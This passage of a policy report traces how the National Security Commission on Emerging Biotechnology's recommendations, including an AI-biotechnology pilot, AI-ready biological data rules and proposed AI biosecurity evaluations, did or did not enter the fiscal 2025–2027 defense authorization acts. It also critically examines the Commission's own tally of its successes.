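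The Commission's final report backed enforcement of gene synthesis screening and proposed over $1 billion for safety and security. But it did not adopt mandatory model evaluations, and its three-phase plan for cloud labs included no customer checks. It also put more emphasis on competition with China, calling for a strategy to "make America innovate faster, and slow China down". Some of the threats it cited in support, such as genetically enhanced soldiers and microbes that eat away at bridges, are imagined scenarios supported by much less evidence than its figures on Chinese trials and manufacturing.

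In its defense, the Commission argued that safety and speed support each other. It said that when rules lag behind the technology, researchers have to stop unexpectedly and lose time, money and public trust. It also favored working with China, "where prudent", on standards to prevent accidents and misuse. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that competition must reduce safety. It is less convincing for AI models themselves, because a developer racing to release one still has little reason to delay for a test that no rule requires.

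Despite the objections, at least one of the four groups supported the report. Two days after its publication, the Federation of American Scientists endorsed the report and its recommendations in *Position on National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Final Report* (2025). It expected the recommendations to produce a unified national strategy, keep the country competitive and bring economic and social benefits.

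### Autonomous discovery and later staff papers

NSCEB's *New Analysis Since April 2025* lists discussion papers on science, competition with China, and regulation. The regulation paper contains 83 policy options. As with the white papers, staff wrote these papers with input from commissioners, and the proposals in them are not necessarily the Commission's official positions.

The most important one for AI is NSCEB's staff paper *The Future of Science* (November 2025). It covers American science as a whole and makes "enabling autonomous scientific discovery" one of its three main themes, alongside making the government a better research partner and opening science to more Americans. In an autonomous laboratory, AI plans an experiment, robots carry it out, and the AI uses the results to choose the next one. This is more automated than the cloud labs in the final report, where scientists typically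 still program the experiments. It would also remove much of the human work that slows the cycle of design and testing.

The staff's argument centered on the race with China. Fierce Biotech's *US commission recommends federal research revamp to avoid losing global biotech edge* quotes their warning that American scientific leadership "is no longer guaranteed". The same passage describes US research funding as stagnating, which understates the cuts made earlier that year.

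In November 2025, President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission and directing the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for science using federal data and computing. The Commission had chosen the same department to run the Web of Biological Data. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reported that the Commission considered the order's ideas consistent with its own analysis of autonomous discovery.

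## How the recommendations entered the defense acts

The Commission can only advise, so its proposals must be included in a bill to become law, and the yearly NDAA is well suited to them. Typically, the Commission's staff draft a proposal, one of its four legislators or a sympathetic colleague sponsors it, and an Armed Services Committee adds it to the defense bill. House and Senate negotiators then decide what stays in the final act.

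Representative Ro Khanna, one of the four, is also the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services subcommittee for cyber and information technology. In July 2025 the subcommittee approved four biotechnology provisions as amendments, according to Breaking Defense's *Biotech boosters win big in both HASC, SASC defense policy bills*. Khanna said afterwards that much work remained, especially on subjects other committees control.

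The main limit of using the NDAA is committee jurisdiction. The Armed Services Committees can easily give the Pentagon orders, but the Department of the Interior, NIST and most of the Department of Energy answer to other committees. A proposal for the whole government therefore tends to enter the NDAA as a narrower version that covers only the Department of Defense.

The other limit is money, since a program in the NDAA still needs an appropriation. Fiscal year 2025 was the first year that the military operated entirely under a continuing resolution, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. A continuing resolution mostly extends the previous year's funding and leaves little room for new programs.

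### Four provisions before the final report

The Commission's first successes came in the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, which became law on 23 December 2024, more than three months before the final report. NSCEB traced them to proposals it had made in May 2024. The staff paper that sets them out, NSCEB's *Policy Options to Promote Biotechnology in the Defense and Intelligence Communities* (2024), is dated March 2024. It contains six options for the NDAA and more for the annual intelligence authorization act, which Congress attached to the NDAA that year. NSCEB (2024) reported that by July the House had passed a bill with all six defense options and the Senate committee had approved five.

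The Commission claimed four provisions in the final act:

- The Department of Defense must publish an annual biotechnology roadmap.
- Section 236 requires a pilot program on AI and biotechnology.
- Section 6401 requires the intelligence agencies to assess the state of biotechnology in China.
- Section 6501 requires an intelligence strategy against foreign adversaries' threatening uses of biotechnology.

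The section numbers for the two intelligence provisions come from the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025).

The staff had suggested a roadmap, a report on workforce needs and a briefing on obstacles to working with allies as separate options. The enacted roadmap covers all three subjects. The Commission's list does not include two other options, which were to encourage the Department to buy bio-based products and to identify critical chemicals that biomanufacturers could make.

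### The pilot program in Section 236

Section 236 follows the staff paper closely. The staff had asked for a public-private "sandbox" to develop "near-term use cases" and pilot demonstrations of AI for biotechnology. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 236* (2024), also uses the phrase "near-term use cases" and requires the Secretary of Defense to run the pilot through one or more public-private partnerships.

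The Secretary may let the partners use a Department laboratory to run experiments that check an AI model's predictions, and may also offer computing and data storage. A company whose model designs enzymes, for instance, could have a military laboratory make the enzymes and test them. The Commission considered this step a bottleneck. But the Department doesn't have to offer the help, and the partners must reimburse it if it does.

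The pilot had to start by 23 December 2025 and must end five years after it starts. The first report to the congressional defense committees was due on the same day. The law calls this an "annual report" but asks for later ones by 1 December "of every other year", which would make the next one due in 2027. Each report must cover:

- the Department's biological data and how the pilot could use it
- the cybersecurity that users need
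- agreements on funding, intellectual property and the transfer of materials
- the use cases and demonstrations, and whether the Department could put the results into operation

A year before the pilot ends, the Secretary must also send Congress a transition plan with a timeline, yearly costs, infrastructure needs and the outcomes of sample projects. The plan describes what the Department could do "if authorized and funded by Congress", so a successful pilot would still need new legislation to become permanent.

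Section 236 provides no money. In July 2025, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed adding $5 million for the sandbox, according to NSCEB's *SASC Recognizes Importance of Biotechnology in Shaping Conventional Warfare* (2025).

It is unclear whether the Department started the pilot on time, or at all. NSCEB's newsletters of July and September 2026 list the Commission's achievements but mention neither the pilot nor the Department's annual roadmap. The pilot's omission is weak evidence of a missed deadline, because the reports go to committees and the law does not require anyone to publish them. The roadmap's omission is slightly stronger evidence, because the Department is supposed to publish the roadmap.

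### The fiscal year 2026 act

The FY2026 NDAA was the first defense act after the Commission's final report. President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025, after votes of 312–112 in the House and 77–20 in the Senate, according to Harvard University's *Congress Wraps Up 2025* (2025). *Biotechnology in the FY 2026 NDAA* (Giordano, 2025) counted 17 biotechnology provisions. *Final FY 2026 NDAA Includes BIOSECURE Act Provisions* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, traced the provisions on the Department's own biotechnology work to the Commission's report.

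The table sets the main provisions beside the nearest recommendations. The report's defense recommendations have numbers beginning with 3.

| Provision | Nearest recommendation | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology Management Office | 1.1a, a national coordination office | Covers one department |
| Defense biotechnology strategy (Section 246) | Several in the 3 series; 4.3b | Asks for plans |
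| Guidance on ethical use by the armed forces | 3 series | Leaves the content to the Department |
| Military requirements that allow bio-based products | 3 series | Removes a barrier but guarantees no purchases |
| AI-ready biological data (Section 245) | 4.1b | Covers only research that the Department funds entirely |
| Senior intelligence officials for biotechnology and more sharing of threat information | 4.2a, in part | Leaves most civilian data alone |

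One provision can address many recommendations without fully carrying out any of them, as the strategy shows. The Senate committee's version listed eight elements, including new commercial plants, promises to buy products in advance, joint purchasing with NATO countries, and a plan for a research challenge to make biology predictable to engineer. The challenge shares the aim of recommendation 4.3b, but the Commission had asked for a $5 billion research program, and the bill called only for a plan to issue a challenge. According to Giordano, the final strategy still covers wargames, manufacturing capacity, supply chains and workforce training.

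The Management Office reports to the Deputy Secretary of Defense and coordinates biotechnology work from research through purchase and upkeep. In June 2026 the Senate committee told the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment to work with it on a briefing about China, according to NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026). This is some indirect evidence that the Management Office exists, since the committee evidently expected it to be working, but the instruction does not cover its staff, budget or results.

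Earlier versions of the intelligence provisions were also more detailed. According to NSCEB's summary, the Senate's intelligence bill would have had the Director of National Intelligence help other agencies review Chinese attempts to acquire genomic data. It would also have steered the intelligence agencies' contracts for certain biotechnology services to US providers.

### Biological data in Section 245

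Section 245 deals most directly with AI. It gives the Secretary of Defense one year to set requirements for collecting and storing biological data so that AI and other advanced computing methods can use it. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 245*, the requirements apply to "qualified biological data resources" from research "entirely funded by the Department of Defense". The Secretary decides what qualifies, based on factors such as a dataset's type, size, sensitivity or amount of federal funding.

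The requirements must specify how to describe data and measure its quality, including whether it is complete and works with other datasets. They must set tiers of cybersecurity and access control, protect individuals' privacy, and allow exceptions, including for data that affects national security. The Secretary must consult the military services, their laboratories, and the companies and universities that receive the Department's research money, so that the rules are not "overly burdensome". The Secretary must also review existing federal standards and adopt them where appropriate.

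Recommendation 4.1b was much broader than Section 245. It called for NIST standards across all federally funded research and $890 million to support them. Section 245 covers only the Department of Defense, provides no money and gives NIST no role, although the Department could adopt a NIST standard if one existed. The word "entirely" in Section 245 also excludes any dataset that the Pentagon and a university paid for together.

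Section 245 also does little to give researchers access to data. Good storage makes data easier to share, but the section creates no common entry point like the Web of Biological Data. As of early December 2026, the Department still has time to meet the 18 December deadline for the requirements.

### The separate history of the BIOSECURE Act

The BIOSECURE Act, the best-known biotechnology provision in the 2026 act, predates the Commission's final report. Members of Congress first introduced it in the 2023–2024 session. It failed partly because critics thought the companies it targeted would get too little due process, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Negotiators left it out of the 2025 NDAA, but an amendment by Senator Bill Hagerty revived it for the 2026 act. It became Section 851 (Gruenspecht, Beck and Cox, *New Biotech Nat'l Security Controls May Have Blunted Impact*,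 2026).

The law bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern", and bars contractors and grant recipients from using that equipment or those services in federally funded work. The 2024 bill named particular companies, but the final text names none, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explained. It covers companies on the Pentagon's existing list of Chinese military companies and has the White House Office of Management and Budget designate others.

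The ban will take effect slowly. According to Goodwin, the budget office has until 18 December 2026 to publish the first list, then 180 days to issue guidance. Regulators get up to another year to change the federal purchasing rules, and the ban begins 60 or 90 days later. If each step takes the full time allowed, the ban starts in August or September 2028, after the three years in which the Commission said the country had to act. Contracts that predate the ban can continue for up to five years.

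Shortly before the act passed, BioCentury's *Defense bill's China, biotech research provisions likely to have limited impact* (2025) predicted modest effects on ties with Chinese companies and on turning military research into products. The long timetable supports the prediction about Chinese companies.

### What stayed outside the law

The largest proposals for the civilian government are still bills. NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* lists several that supporters offered as amendments to the House's FY2027 NDAA.

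| Bill | Recommendation | What it would do | Offered as an amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Biotechnology Initiative Act | 1.1a, 1.2a, 2.1a, 6.2a | Create the national coordination office | Yes |
| Web of Biological Data Act | 4.1a | Give researchers one entry point to biological data | Not listed |
| SCALE Biology Act | 4.1b, in part | Start a NIST research program on biological measurement | Yes |
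| America's Living Library Act | 4.1c | Sequence organisms on public lands | Yes |
| Independence Investment Fund Act | 2.2a | Let the Treasury invest in technology companies | Yes |

Senators and representatives from both parties introduced the Web of Biological Data Act on 11 June 2026, 14 months after the Commission said that Congress "must" create the system.

Gene synthesis screening has made even less progress in the defense bills. None of the 13 amendments on the Commission's list would require companies to screen orders for dangerous DNA, nor would any provision the Commission highlighted in the two committees' bills for 2027. Screening applies mainly to private companies and their civilian customers, so it fits poorly in a bill about the Pentagon.

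Most of the $15 billion is also missing. Breaking Defense reported that, for fiscal year 2026, the House committee added $34 million for biotechnology research and data and the Senate committee added $25 million. The Senate committee also proposed a construction project at the Naval Research Laboratory, which Breaking Defense put at $137 million and the Commission at $157 million. Even using the higher figure and assuming that none of these amounts overlap, the total is $216 million, about 7 percent of the roughly $3 billion a year that the Commission wanted. Most of that money would pay for one building, and the committees were proposing to authorize it, not appropriate it.

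Appropriators have given the Commission's ideas some support. In 2026, according to NSCEB's newsletter, House appropriators used a committee report to encourage the National Institutes of Health to study a platform for linking AI-ready medical datasets. Agencies usually follow such reports, but the reports are not statutes, so the newsletter overstates this one's force when it describes it as having "the weight of law" once the bill leaves committee.

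### The fiscal year 2027 act

The committees' bills for 2027 would add more. NSCEB's *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* (2026) lists provisions in the House bill for biotechnology research prizes, a pilot program for manufacturing close to deployed troops, and a pilot program for cloud laboratories. The cloud laboratory pilot resembles recommendation 4.1d, with the Department of Defense in place of the National Science Foundation.

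Section 1654 of the Senate committee's bill goes further on AI safety than the Commission's final report. It would require the Department to develop a framework for evaluating and reducing the biosecurity risks of AI models, and would bar it from buying models that don't conform. Hopkins and colleagues had asked for mandatory evaluations in 2024, but the Commission did not adopt the idea. The Senate version would apply only to models the Pentagon buys, though developers that want military contracts would have a reason to comply.

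The bill has had unusual trouble getting through Congress. The House approved it by 216 to 212 on 22 July 2026, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before for the same reason. House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a disputed voter identification bill that had stalled in the Senate.

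The NDAA still appears to be pending in early December. *Defense, 2027*, a November summary from Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee, cites it by its Senate bill number, S. 4784, which suggests that it had not become law. If Congress finishes it after 31 December, the Commission will no longer exist to argue for its provisions.

### The Commission's count

The Commission has published running totals of its success, but it changed what it was counting.

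| Date | Legislative action of any kind | Became law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | 32 provisions | 21 provisions |
| 1 June 2026 | 36 recommendations | 26 provisions |
| 1 August 2026 | 40 recommendations | 26 provisions, reflecting 25 recommendations "in full or in part" |

The January figures come from NSCEB's *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026), and the later ones from its newsletters. The change from 32 to 40 in the middle column is not evidence of growth, because 32 is a count of bill sections and the other numbers are counts of proposals. Several provisions can reflect one recommendation, and a single provision, such as the defense strategy, can reflect several recommendations.

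The total of 25 doesn't show that Congress enacted half of the final report's 49 recommendations, because a recommendation enacted "in part" can count even if much of it was left out. Section 245, for example, could count as a match for 4.1b even though it omits every other agency and the $890 million. The total may also include proposals from outside the 49. The Commission's list of amendments gives the source of one bill as an "Additional Consideration" rather than a numbered recommendation.

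The January total of 21 equals the four provisions from the 2025 act plus the 17 that Giordano counted in the 2026 act. If the Commission added those two numbers, it credited itself with every biotechnology provision in the 2026 act, including BIOSECURE. The match may be a coincidence, since neither the review's opening message nor the newsletters itemize the total. No NDAA became law between January and June 2026, so the five extra provisions in the June total must have come from other laws or from a recount.

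Even a close match does not prove that the Commission caused the law. The evidence of its influence is strong for Section 236, where the staff paper came first and Congress kept the paper's distinctive wording. It is also good for the Senate committee's proposed funding for AI-ready data, which the Commission's summary labels "NSCEB Recommendation". Khanna's role is harder to separate from the Commission's, because a legislator who sits on the Commission can bring ideas to it as well as take ideas from it.

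Congress had already appropriated $400 million in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 for BioMADE, a public-private biomanufacturing partnership, to develop a network of trial-production plants, according to NSCEB's *Field Biotechnology at Scale across the Force*. The House Armed Services Committee's *The FY26 NDAA* says the 2026 act "codifies" biotechnology programs that expand the Department's manufacturing capacity. "Codifies" usually means writing existing programs into statute, so Congress might well have done this without the Commission.
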